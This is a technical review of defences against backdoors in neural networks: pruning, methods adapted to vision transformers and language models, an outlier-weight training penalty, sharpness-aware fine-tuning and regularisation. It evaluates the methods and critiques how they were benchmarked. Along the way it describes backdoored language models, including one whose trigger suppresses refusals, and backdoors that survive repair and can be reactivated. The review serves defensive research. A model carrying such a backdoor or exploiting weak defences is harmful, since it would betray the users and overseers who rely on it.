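Neural Cleanse and two other detectors could find backdoors from BadNets, but Narcissus, a recent clean-label attack, evaded them. If the defender can't reconstruct a trigger, she can't use it to rank neurons for pruning.

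### Choosing a threshold without the trigger

Wu and colleagues tested each defence against BadNets and Blend on CIFAR-10 while varying one important setting. For ANP, CLP and entropy-based pruning, the pruning threshold strongly affected both attack success and clean accuracy. I-BAU's setting made little difference. A pruning method's benchmark score therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose its threshold.

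BackdoorBench picks ANP's threshold using attack success on the test set, which a real defender can't measure, so it probably overestimates how well ANP would work in practice. In the other benchmark, Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them.

A fairer test would have the defender tune each method on clean images only. The defender might still choose a poor threshold, because one that preserves clean accuracy can leave the backdoor working, as happened with RNP.

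Default settings also transferred poorly between datasets. For each defence, Abad and colleagues measured how far attack success on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K was from the average over the three. Only I-BAU, PDB and a method called Trap and Replace were consistent. But I-BAU and Trap and Replace lost most or all of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB failed to run on it. Their consistency is therefore not evidence that their defaults work everywhere.

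### Whether low attack success means the backdoor is gone

Attack success measures how the network responds to one trigger. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found that repaired networks with low attack success can retain a backdoor that altered triggers can reactivate. An attack success rate of 0% therefore doesn't show that the repair removed the backdoor.

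Lin and colleagues reset the suspicious weights in a network backdoored with the Blend attack. When they then fine-tuned the network on clean images, a little of the backdoor returned. Part of it must have survived the reset, because the clean images contained no trigger from which the network could have relearned it.

Robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network labels correctly, is a somewhat stricter test. But measuring it still requires the trigger, so a defender who has only the network and some clean images can't measure either quantity. She has to rely on other people's results with the method, on attacks that may not resemble the one she faces.

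### Vision transformers

Nearly all the evidence on pruning comes from convolutional networks, but many of the largest image models and almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces, either patches of an image or short fragments of text called tokens. It represents each piece by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and updates the embeddings in a series of blocks. Each block has several attention heads, which move information between pieces, and an MLP, a small fully connected network that processes each piece separately.

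Transformers break several assumptions behind the pruning methods. Their blocks have no convolutional channels, so the defender has to decide whether to remove heads, MLP layers, neurons inside an MLP, or dimensions of the embedding. Transformers also usually normalise values using the current input rather than statistics stored from training, so batch-norm statistics pruning has no stored statistics to compare, and ANP and CLP need changes. Many transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth function that lets small negative values through. A neuron that does nothing useful may then still have a non-zero output, and positive and negative values can cancel in its mean activation, which makes Fine-Pruning's ranking harder to interpret.

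Defences tend to work less well on vision transformers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites BackdoorBench's CIFAR-100 results as evidence that defences designed for convolutional models perform significantly worse on them. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an attack success rate of about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but about 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences preserved the accuracy of the convolutional networks but not of ViT-B/16. The one clear exception was Metasift. On ImageNet-1K, it worked at least as well on ViT-B/16 as on the other networks, perhaps because it filters the training data instead of editing the network.

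Dunnett and colleagues adapted their own pruning method to ViT-B/16 by learning masks for the embedding dimensions in each block. They tested it on German traffic signs with three attacks, each poisoning 10% of the data. Because vision transformers can still work well after losing many of their parts, the researchers left out the term that normally limits how much the method prunes. They call the work preliminary and leave open which parts of a transformer are best to prune. The matrices that determine what each attention head attends to and what information it passes on are another candidate.

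Vision transformers can be pruned heavily without hurting clean accuracy, but this doesn't necessarily make them easy to repair, because the same redundancy may give the backdoor many routes through the network. In the federated-learning experiments on MNIST, a modest increase in width made zeroing extreme weights ineffective.

### Language models

Backdoor research has concentrated on images and classification, and *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes open-ended text generation as underexplored. Work on pruning language models is recent, and there are too few published results to compare methods. The studies here remove parts of the model, and none tests a limit on extreme weights or activations.

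Several assumptions from image classification fail for text. Neural Cleanse, Adversarial Weight Masking and the MMAC caps all search for harmful patterns by adjusting pixels a little at a time. Tokens are discrete, so these methods can't make similarly small changes to a word. RNP identifies the attacker's target from a short list of labels, which a model that writes text doesn't have. Researchers also have to define attack success for each behaviour, such as answering a request that the model should refuse.

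A backdoor can also enter at more stages. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, lists pretraining, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and learning from examples in the prompt. Pruning can't remove a backdoor introduced through prompt examples, because the backdoor is in the prompt, not the weights.

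#### Removing attention heads

Some text classifiers have attention heads that behave abnormally when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls these "drifting" heads and removes them to measure how much they contribute to the backdoor. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, removing one type, called separator heads, improved accuracy on triggered reviews by 22.29%. Removing the other two types helped much less.

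This experiment shows that the heads contribute to the backdoor, but it isn't a defence and the paper doesn't propose it as one. A defender would need triggered text to identify the heads. The experiment measures how many triggered reviews get their correct label back, which is different from attack success.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune without the trigger or a clean model for comparison. The methods rank heads using gradients, differences within each layer, reinforcement learning and Bayesian estimates of uncertainty, among others. Each repeatedly removes the heads that seem least informative and checks validation accuracy to avoid removing too many. Fine-Pruning does much the same with channels, and it has the same weakness, which is that validation accuracy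 doesn't measure whether the backdoor still works.

The best ranking depended on the attack, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which to use. Gradients worked best when the trigger was a particular sentence structure, while reinforcement learning and the Bayesian method did better when it was a writing style.

#### Removing half the model

*ToxScreen* (2026), which provides the most informative numbers, tests whether backdoors are more localised than a language model's general abilities. If they are, pruning the right part should remove the backdoor and leave most of the abilities intact. The experiments remove 10%, 50% or 90% of the attention heads, the MLP layers or the individual weights. Individual weights are removed by magnitude pruning across the whole model, by magnitude pruning within each layer, or at random.

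The table gives approximate results at 50% pruning for two backdoors. One stops the model from refusing requests it would normally refuse, and the other changes the sentiment of its output. General ability is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Backdoor | What the researchers removed | Attack success before | After | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
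| Refusal | Attention heads | 21% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal | MLP layers | 21% | 7% | 0.58 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal | Weights across the whole model | 21% | 2% | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Sentiment | Heads or MLP layers | 46% | 26% | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The paper concludes that the hypothesis holds for the refusal backdoor when the researchers remove heads or MLP layers, since the model keeps about 75% of its MMLU score. That percentage overstates how much ability remains. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 0.25, and only the part of the score above 0.25 reflects ability. By this measure, the model loses between 39% and 45% of its ability, while attack success falls by 52% or 67%. The removal therefore weakens the backdoor more than general ability, but not by much. For the sentiment backdoor, the two fall almost equally, with attack success down 43% and ability down 42%.

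Removing individual weights nearly eliminated the refusal backdoor, but it left the model with an MMLU score of 0.30, which is close to guessing. The model may fail to carry out the attacker's request because it has lost most of its general ability.

None of this tests whether the backdoors depend on outlier weights. Magnitude pruning normally removes the smallest weights and keeps the largest, the opposite of what Wu, Zhu and colleagues did in the federated setting. If the refusal backdoor had depended only on a few very large weights, magnitude pruning might have left it working. But the damage to the rest of the model makes that hard to judge.

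#### Neurons and adapters

Researchers have also begun to prune neurons in language models, as in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). One difficulty is that methods such as ANP take a lot of computation, because they have to run the model forwards and backwards many times.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* shows some of the changes needed to use ANP on larger models. The researchers applied ANP only to the model's adapter and normally used 500 clean samples. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, they had to use 128 because of the computing resources required. They also set the perturbation budget to 0.012 and the pruning threshold to 0.5, compared with Wu and Wang's 0.4 and 0.2 for ResNet-18. The perturbation budget was about 33 times smaller, a large change for a method its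 designers described as insensitive to its settings.

Working only on the adapter is reasonable when the defender trusts the rest of the model. Someone who downloads a complete model from an unknown source can't assume the rest is safe, and pruning the adapter wouldn't change a backdoor in the other weights.

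## A training penalty on outlier weights

Most of the defences so far edit a network after training, whereas a penalty on outlier weights acts during training. Zhao and colleagues published one in April 2026 but designed it for catastrophic overfitting, a fault that appears without an attacker. Its relevance to backdoors depends on how similar they are to catastrophic overfitting.

### Catastrophic overfitting

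Adversarial training teaches a network to resist adversarial examples by training on them. For each training image, an algorithm looks for a small alteration that raises the loss, and the network then trains on the altered image with its correct label. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps, and each one needs another pass forwards and backwards through the network. Fast adversarial training saves time by taking a single large step, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

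$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{\xi}\Big(\delta_0+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_0}\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta_0;\theta),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $\delta_0$ the starting alteration and $\epsilon$ the step size. The clipping keeps the change to each pixel within the budget $\xi$. ANP applies the same shortcut to neurons instead of pixels.

Zhao and colleagues study two versions. FGSM-RS starts each search from a random alteration, while FGSM-MEP starts from a running average of alterations found in earlier passes through the data. FGSM-MEP also adds a term that keeps the network's predictions similar before and after the step.

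FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP can both fail suddenly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. FGSM-RS failed in the 13th pass through the data and FGSM-MEP in the 12th. By the end of training, the FGSM-RS network classified 76.62% of test images correctly under the one-step attack it had trained on, but 0% under PGD-10, which takes ten steps. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore make the network look very robust.

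### How far the comparison with backdoors holds

Zhao and colleagues argue that an affected network has two pathways, one for the picture's content and one that responds to the one-step alteration. A backdoored network would likewise have an ordinary pathway and one that responds to the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the pathways in the directions of the alterations. In a healthy network, after five training passes, the alterations for different classes formed separate groups. In an affected network, after 20 passes, the groups overlapped completely, with a measured distance of zero between classes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a separate pathway had taken over the gradient, which determines the alteration. The affected FGSM-RS network still classified 80.80% of clean images correctly, so it must also have kept features that respond to the images themselves.

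They also claim that the alterations contain a trigger for each class, a component that is much the same for every image in the class. To test this, they kept a running average of the alterations for each class and added a training term that pushed new alterations away from that average. With this term, catastrophic overfitting didn't occur, and the final accuracy of FGSM-RS under PGD-10 was 33.99% instead of zero. The term also worked on CIFAR-100 and with another network.

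The evidence for class triggers is suggestive but not conclusive. A term that pushes alterations away from their average also makes them more varied, and earlier researchers had attributed catastrophic overfitting to a lack of variety. It's also odd that alterations containing a different trigger for each class overlap completely. Zhao and colleagues say the triggers make up only a small part of the alteration, at least for FGSM-MEP.

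Backdoor repairs provide more practical evidence. When catastrophic overfitting appeared, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the network for one pass on clean images with each of five methods from the backdoor literature. With FGSM-RS, ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights gave a final accuracy of 34.35% under PGD-10. They write that catastrophic overfitting tends to return after fine-tuning, so they wanted a more lasting remedy. However, four of the five methods ended all three FGSM-RS runs without it.

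Catastrophic overfitting also differs from a backdoor in important ways. The training algorithm computes the pattern from the network itself, so nobody plants it. The pattern also leads the network to the correct label, whereas a backdoor trigger usually leads it to a wrong one. So even if both faults involve a shortcut from a pattern to a label, the shortcuts could look different in the weights.

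### The penalty

Because some attackers write a backdoor directly into a network's weights, Zhao and colleagues compared the weights of clean and backdoored networks. In the backdoored networks, they found weights very far from their layer's mean. The comparison doesn't show whether these outliers cause the backdoor or result from it, but Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that most of the backdoor pathway runs through them.

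They therefore add the following penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\sum_{l\in\mathcal{C}}\;\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+\alpha}-\eta\right)|w-\bar w_l|,\qquad \bar w_l=\frac{1}{|W_l|}\sum_{w\in W_l}|w|$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of convolutional layers, $W_l$ contains the weights of layer $l$, and $\bar w_l$ is the mean absolute value of those weights.

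- The distance $|w-\bar w_l|$ measures how far a weight is from its layer's mean. A weight exactly at the mean costs nothing.
- Dividing this distance by $\bar w_l$ gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the layer's overall scale. A weight of 0.2 might be ordinary in one layer and an outlier in another. The constant $\alpha$, set to $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero.
- The exponential makes the cost rise steeply with the ratio. With $\eta=10$, it equals about 0.00012 at a ratio of 1, exactly 1 at a ratio of 10, and 7.4 at a ratio of 12.

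The slope of the penalty, rather than its size, determines how hard training pushes a weight back. If we treat $\bar w_l$ as fixed and ignore $\alpha$, the slope at a ratio of $r$ is $(1+r)\,e^{r-\eta}$. This is about 0.00025 at a ratio of 1 and 11 at a ratio of 10, so the push is roughly 45,000 times as strong at the higher ratio. An ordinary $L_2$ penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, would push a weight ten times as large only ten times as hard.

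The setting $\eta$ controls the strength of the whole penalty, although it looks like a threshold. Since $e^{r-\eta}=e^{-\eta}e^{r}$, lowering $\eta$ from 10 to 9 multiplies the penalty on every weight by about 2.7. Here $\eta$ replaces the coefficient $\lambda$ that usually multiplies a regulariser.

The notation leaves two points unclear. The first is whether $w$ keeps its sign. The formula subtracts the mean $\bar w_l$ from $w$, and this mean is always positive because it averages absolute values. Suppose the mean is 0.02. Read literally, the formula gives a weight of 0.22 a ratio of 10 and a weight of −0.22 a ratio of 12, which makes the penalty on the negative weight about nine times as large. The penalty would also pull ordinary negative weights very slightly towards the positive mean. If $w$ stands for the weight's size, both weights have a ratio of 10. Outliers are penalised heavily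 on either reading, but someone reimplementing the penalty would have to choose between them.

It is also unclear which setting the paper's sensitivity test varies. The paper calls it $\beta$, but the penalty has no $\beta$, and elsewhere in the paper $\beta$ is the strength of FGSM-MEP's extra term. In the test, a small $\beta$ restrained ordinary weights as well as outliers, and a large $\beta$ let the outliers remain. Changing $\eta$ has the same effect, while changing a coefficient that multiplies the penalty would have the opposite effect, so $\beta$ is probably $\eta$ under another name. If so, $\eta$ needs tuning, because the penalty can be too strong or too weak.

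The penalty also covers only convolutional weights, so a channel can still become strong through a large batch-normalisation scale, which CLP's score includes.

### Results in fast adversarial training

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at a budget of 16/255. AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks. The best checkpoint is the saved copy of the network with the highest accuracy under PGD-10, usually from before the fault appeared.

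| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, best checkpoint | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 12.63% |
| FGSM-RS, final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS with penalty, final | 74.84% | 46.81% | 36.21% | 15.70% |
| FGSM-MEP, best checkpoint | 59.01% | 35.69% | 28.66% | 12.39% |
| FGSM-MEP, final | 82.37% | 71.19% | 13.13% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP with penalty, final | 65.33% | 46.19% | 40.06% | 22.21% |

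The penalty raised final accuracy under PGD-10 from 0.00% to 36.21% with FGSM-RS and from 13.13% to 40.06% with FGSM-MEP. (The paper also gives 11.40% for the FGSM-MEP network without the penalty, presumably from another run.) For each version, all three runs with the penalty stayed stable, while every run without it failed. On the same task, neither an $L_2$ penalty nor weight clipping was as stable.

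The best checkpoint is a fairer baseline, since someone who noticed the failure could go back to it. Compared with that checkpoint, the penalty raises accuracy under PGD-10 by 10 to 11 points and also raises clean accuracy. The final networks without the penalty do better on clean images, but they have lost most or all of their resistance to stronger attacks.

The penalty works about as well as PBD, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that makes a network's predictions on clean and altered images agree. PBD's final accuracy under PGD-10 was 34.76% with FGSM-RS and 39.26% with FGSM-MEP, slightly below the penalty's. Under AutoAttack, PBD was ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Discouraging outliers can therefore prevent this fault, but methods that don't target weights can too.

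### Unlearnable examples

Zhao and colleagues then tried the penalty on unlearnable examples, a problem closer to data poisoning. These are correctly labelled training images that someone has altered slightly so that a network trained on them does badly on clean images. Each alteration works like a trigger for the image's own class, so the network can learn the alterations instead of the content of the pictures. The alterations are meant to make the data useless for training, rather than to control what the network predicts.

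The alterations can differ from image to image or be the same for every image in a class. Zhao and colleagues found the image-by-image kind easy to defeat. Adding random noise to the training set raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 13.58% to 94.22%. They therefore tested the penalty on alterations shared by a whole class, adding it to ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy after 60 passes through the data.

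| Training | Pixels changed by up to 4/255 | Up to 6/255 | Up to 8/255 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 17.50% | 10.05% | 9.85% | 15.4 minutes |
| Ordinary with outlier penalty | 86.71% | 86.48% | 46.57% | 15.5 minutes |
| Adversarial | 86.95% | 86.89% | 86.32% | 36.8 minutes |

At the two smaller budgets, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training and took less than half the time. It added 0.1 minutes to ordinary training. This is better evidence for the penalty than the results on catastrophic overfitting, because here someone else has put a pattern in the data and the training procedure is ordinary.

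At 8/255, however, the penalty recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Zhao and colleagues explain that a strong alteration is easy to associate directly with a label, so the network doesn't need outlier weights to detect it. They add that an alteration that resembles the features of a class effectively turns the images into a different dataset. With no limit on the alterations, they found no outlier weights and the penalty had no effect.

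If that explanation is right, the penalty looks less promising as a defence against backdoors. The BadNets checkerboard changes some pixels from one extreme to the other, and a Blend trigger at 20% strength can change a pixel by up to 51/255. Both are far above the level at which the penalty began to fail. The comparison is loose, since a checkerboard covers only nine pixels and the attacker stamps it on only some of the training images. The penalty might do better against barely visible triggers, although Li, Jiang and Yi suggested that LIRA, whose trigger is hard to see, has backdoor filters with smaller weights than simpler attacks do.

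Someone could settle this by training on poisoned data with and without the penalty and comparing attack success rates. The paper's main text reports no attack success rate on ordinary backdoors. The closest evidence comes from other methods of reducing large weights or from regularisation more generally.

### Fine-tuning that disturbs large weights most

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) began by examining why fine-tuning often fails. They fine-tuned a network with a Blend backdoor for 100 passes over a clean 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. As in the BackdoorBench tests, the network already fitted the clean images, so fine-tuning barely moved its weights.

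They also found that neurons with larger weights tended to respond more strongly to the trigger. CLP relies on much the same observation. Their method, FT-SAM, therefore fine-tunes the network so that it still works when its largest weights change:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\max_{\|\mathbf{T}_{\mathbf{w}}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ contains the weights, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a perturbation of them, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean images. The diagonal matrix $\mathbf{T}_{\mathbf{w}}$ contains the absolute value of each weight, so larger weights can be perturbed more. The setting $\rho$ limits the total perturbation.

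For each batch of images, FT-SAM estimates the worst perturbation in one step:

$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}=\rho\,\frac{\mathbf{T}_{\mathbf{w}}^{2}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w})}{\|\mathbf{T}_{\mathbf{w}}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w})\|_2}$$

FT-SAM then computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones. Because $\mathbf{T}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is squared, the perturbation moves a weight of 4.0 by 400 times as much as a weight of 0.2 with the same gradient. To keep the loss low under such large perturbations, training has to make the network depend less on its large weights. Unlike the outlier penalty, FT-SAM does not penalise the size of weights.

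The table gives average results for PreAct-ResNet18 when the defender has 5% of the training data. The CIFAR-10 figures cover ten attacks and the others cover eight.

| Dataset | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After FT-SAM | Clean accuracy before | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.71% | 38.81% | 2.47% | 91.24% | 92.10% |
| German traffic signs | 97.71% | 62.43% | 0.57% | 97.35% | 97.02% |
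| Tiny ImageNet | 89.64% | 41.76% | 1.16% | 56.35% | 52.18% |

On CIFAR-10, the next best defence tested was I-BAU, which left 5.73% attack success, while ANP left 30.12%. The rise in average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from two networks with clean-label backdoors, which started at only about 84.5% and gained more than 6 points each. Accuracy fell by half a point on average across the other eight. With only 1% of the training set, FT-SAM still kept attack success below 5% for all ten attacks.

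After FT-SAM, most neurons had smaller weights, and the neurons with the largest weights had changed the most, as one would expect if backdoors rely on large weights. When Zhu and colleagues used the same perturbation limit for every weight, average attack success was higher and clean accuracy was lower, so adjusting the limit to each weight's size helps.

None of this shows that backdoors depend on the outliers that the penalty targets. Zhu and colleagues measured the combined size of each neuron's weights, which can be large without any single extreme weight. FT-SAM also shrinks weights while moving the network to a region where the loss changes slowly as the weights change, and that move alone might remove a backdoor. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) builds directly on this idea. It proposes fine-tuning with a penalty on how sharply the loss curves,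 whatever the size of the weights, and a further term to preserve clean accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues tested an ordinary $L_2$ penalty on the weights. They fine-tuned backdoored networks to minimise $\mathcal{L}+\gamma\|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This somewhat weakened several difficult backdoors, but the right value of $\gamma$ varied a lot between attacks, and removing a backdoor completely usually reduced clean accuracy a lot.

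That result is a reason for caution about any penalty on weights, but it doesn't rule out the one that Zhao and colleagues propose. An $L_2$ penalty penalizes all the weights, including those that clean accuracy depends on, whereas theirs barely affects typical weights. Theirs might therefore preserve more clean accuracy, but it would also be weaker against a backdoor that spreads over many ordinary weights. Preventing a backdoor from forming during training may also be easier or harder than removing one by fine-tuning.

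### Regularisation when the training data is poisoned

Other researchers have tested regularisation during training, which is when the outlier penalty would apply. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), the most effective regulariser was the soft nearest neighbour loss, which depends on how much the classes mix in the network's internal representations. It was a partial defence at best, lowering average attack success from 82% to 51%. Its results also varied more between runs than those of the other regularisers.

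In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) studied how well someone could defend a model against backdoors just by choosing better training settings. They measured this by the resistance point, roughly the share of the training data an attacker must poison for the backdoor to reach half its maximum success.

The defender doesn't know what trigger to expect, so the method uses a deliberately easy one, a random pattern covering 5% of the input.

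1. Find settings that give high clean accuracy.
2. Train with these settings on data poisoned at different rates, and find the resistance point.
3. Poison the data at twice that rate, and search for settings that give high clean accuracy but low attack success.
4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

The search covers ordinary settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. It also covers three simple regularisers: changing some labels at random, limiting the size of the gradient, and adding noise to the gradient.

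On CIFAR-10, the resistance point for the easy trigger rose from 0.006% of the data (3 images) to 0.032% (16 images). Clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. The new settings also raised the resistance points of four more realistic backdoors by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.5 points. For a single-pixel trigger, the attacker needed 0.588% of the data instead of 0.194%.

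These gains are useful when poisoning is difficult for the attacker, but most tests of pruning use attacks with far more poisoned images. A resistance point of 0.588% is about 294 images, while Wu and Wang's checkerboard attack used 2,250. Larger gains in resistance reduced accuracy much more. Clean accuracy fell to 74.5% when the easy trigger's resistance point was raised about ninefold, and to 46.9% when it was raised about a hundredfold.

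Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also estimated how much each setting contributed to resistance on CIFAR-10. Weight decay, which is closely related to an $L_2$ penalty, scored only 0.01, compared with 0.07 for momentum and 0.06 for random labels. So within the range they searched, shrinking all the weights a little made almost no difference. This gives no reason to expect that smaller weights alone will prevent a backdoor, though it doesn't test a penalty on outliers.

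Their more resistant settings also lowered accuracy on cats when they removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10. A network that learns less from small groups of unusual examples will learn less from both poisoned images and rare classes. An outlier penalty could have the same effect if rare classes depend on unusually large weights. Average clean accuracy might not show this, so a test of the penalty should report accuracy for each class.

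In federated learning, malicious clients choose their own training settings, so a defence may have to rely on regularisation by honest clients. In 2020, Wu and colleagues added an $L_2$ penalty to the federated training of their MNIST classifier. Penalising every layer risked lowering clean accuracy, but penalising only the last convolutional layer, the layer in which they zeroed extreme weights, made the backdoor harder to insert. A stronger penalty gave more protection but lowered accuracy.

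Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, varied the honest clients' learning rate, batch size, momentum, weight decay and number of local passes through the data. They found that well-chosen values limited backdoors regardless of the malicious clients' settings. Against A3FL, an attack that adapts its trigger as the shared model changes, tuning reduced attack success by up to 20.9 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. After the attackers left, the backdoor stayed above 50% success for up to 98.6% less time.

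Part of the explanation may be that earlier tests made the attacks look too strong. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it constant, the backdoor faded much sooner, although clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. Their main results come from changing several settings together, so they can't be attributed to weight decay. The results still suggest that outlier penalties should be compared with well-tuned ordinary training, because a poorly tuned baseline would make a penalty look better than it is.

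## Clamping and penalising compared

Zhao and colleagues contrast their outlier penalty with backdoor pruning methods, which they say "typically clamp weights", citing three papers. Two of these papers introduced ANP (Wu and Wang) and RNP (Li and colleagues). Both methods clamp the masks they use to choose which neurons to remove, not the weights. The surviving neurons keep their original weights, including any outliers.

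The third citation, *DeepVenom* (2024), appears to present an attack rather than a pruning defence, because its title describes persistent backdoors that exploit disturbances to weights in computer memory.

The claim would be true if "clamping" loosely meant holding something fixed, because pruning holds weights at zero. But pruning does this to all of a neuron's weights, large and small, so "clamping" would no longer describe a way to treat outliers.

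The contrast that does hold is between hard edits, such as pruning, zeroing and clipping, and the soft cost of a penalty, which a large weight can survive. (Zhao and colleagues call their penalty a "constraint", which is also loose, since it doesn't forbid any value.)

### One outlier among 100 weights

In an invented example, a layer has 50 weights of 0.01, 49 weights of −0.01, and one weight of 0.16. The mean is 0.0017 and the standard deviation is 0.0188. The penalty instead uses the mean absolute value, which is 0.0115. The outlier's ratio on that scale is $(0.16-0.0115)/0.0115$, or about 12.9.

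- Zeroing beyond three standard deviations, the rule that Wu and colleagues use in federated learning, puts the upper limit at about 0.058. The outlier becomes 0.
- Clipping at the same limit moves the outlier to 0.058.
- Clipping at a ratio of 10 moves it to $0.0115+10\times0.0115$, or about 0.127. (If the ratio were simply the weight divided by the mean, the limit would be 0.115.)
- The penalty leaves the outlier at 0.16 for the moment but adds a gradient of about 256, which pushes it down at the next training step.

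The three hard edits leave the other 99 weights unchanged. If the trigger's signal passes through the outlier, zeroing blocks it completely, clipping at 0.058 lets 36% of it through, and clipping at 0.127 lets 79% through. Clipping at 0.127 might not disable a backdoor.

Pruning would also remove some ordinary weights. Suppose the layer has 20 channels with five weights each and no batch normalisation. The outlier's channel then scores far above the others, so the rule from Zheng and colleagues, with its limit of three standard deviations, removes the whole channel, setting the outlier and four ordinary weights to 0.

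To get the gradient of 256, take the layer's mean $\bar w$ as fixed and ignore the tiny constant $\alpha$ in the penalty. For a weight above the mean, with ratio $r=(w-\bar w)/\bar w$, the product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dw}\Big[e^{\,r-\eta}\,(w-\bar w)\Big]=e^{\,r-\eta}+\frac{w-\bar w}{\bar w}\,e^{\,r-\eta}=(1+r)\,e^{\,r-\eta}$$

With $r=12.9$ and $\eta=10$, this is about 256. Including $\alpha$ lowers it to about 253. A weight of 0.01 has a ratio of only 0.13 and a gradient of about 0.00006 in size, so the penalty pushes the outlier more than four million times as hard. An ordinary $L_2$ penalty would push it only 16 times as hard, so one strong enough to control the outlier would also push noticeably on the ordinary weights.

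The penalty depends on how far the outlier is from the mean, so unless the mean is treated as fixed, training can also lower the penalty by raising the mean. If the software differentiates through the mean, the outlier's gradient falls to about 223, and each ordinary weight gets a gradient of about 33 that pushes it away from zero. In a real layer with perhaps millions of weights, the push on each would be much smaller, but it could still exceed 0.00006. The published formula allows either choice, so anyone reimplementing the penalty should probably hold the mean fixed.

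### Where a penalised weight settles

A penalised weight settles where the push from the penalty equals the pull from the data. In the invented layer, with the mean still fixed at 0.0115, a pull of 0.01 would hold a weight at about 0.055, and a pull of 1 would hold it at about 0.101. Because a hundredfold increase in the pull less than doubles the weight, the penalty works much like a limit that gives way slightly when the pull is strong.

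Keeping a weight at a ratio of 10 would require a gradient of 11 from the data, which would be very large for a single weight. In practice, the penalty with $\eta=10$ therefore probably keeps weights well below that ratio, while clipping at a ratio of 10 lets them reach it.

The standard-deviation rule defines outliers differently. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, their mean absolute value is about 0.8 standard deviations. A ratio of 10 then puts the upper limit at about 8.8 standard deviations, which almost no weight would reach by chance. But about 0.27% of the weights would lie beyond three standard deviations. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has about 2.4 million weights, so zeroing those beyond three standard deviations would remove roughly 6,400 of them even if the network had no backdoor.

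A limit calculated from the layer also changes once the defender applies it, so the result of "clipping at three standard deviations" depends on how many times she clips. In the invented layer, the outlier accounts for nearly half of the standard deviation. Clipping it to 0.058 lowers the limit to about 0.035, and applying the rule again lowers the outlier to about 0.035 too.

### Why a clipped weight can grow back

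Clipping changes a weight but not the loss function. If the loss on the training data was lower with the weight at 0.16 than at 0.058, further training will tend to push the weight back up. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant gradient of magnitude 0.05 pushing the weight up, it grows by 0.005 per step and returns to 0.16 in about 20 steps, while one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps.

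Clipping after every training step keeps a weight from growing past the limit, but the weight will then tend to stay at the limit, and other weights can grow to make up the difference. For example, two weights of 0.1 carry more of the trigger's signal than one of 0.16. A penalty doesn't prevent other weights from compensating either, but it keeps acting as the weights change and gets stronger as each one grows.

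Whether a backdoor weight grows back depends on the data, because the gradient of a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. If that input is zero on every clean picture, fine-tuning on clean data can't restore the weight. Poisoned pictures can restore it because they make the input non-zero.

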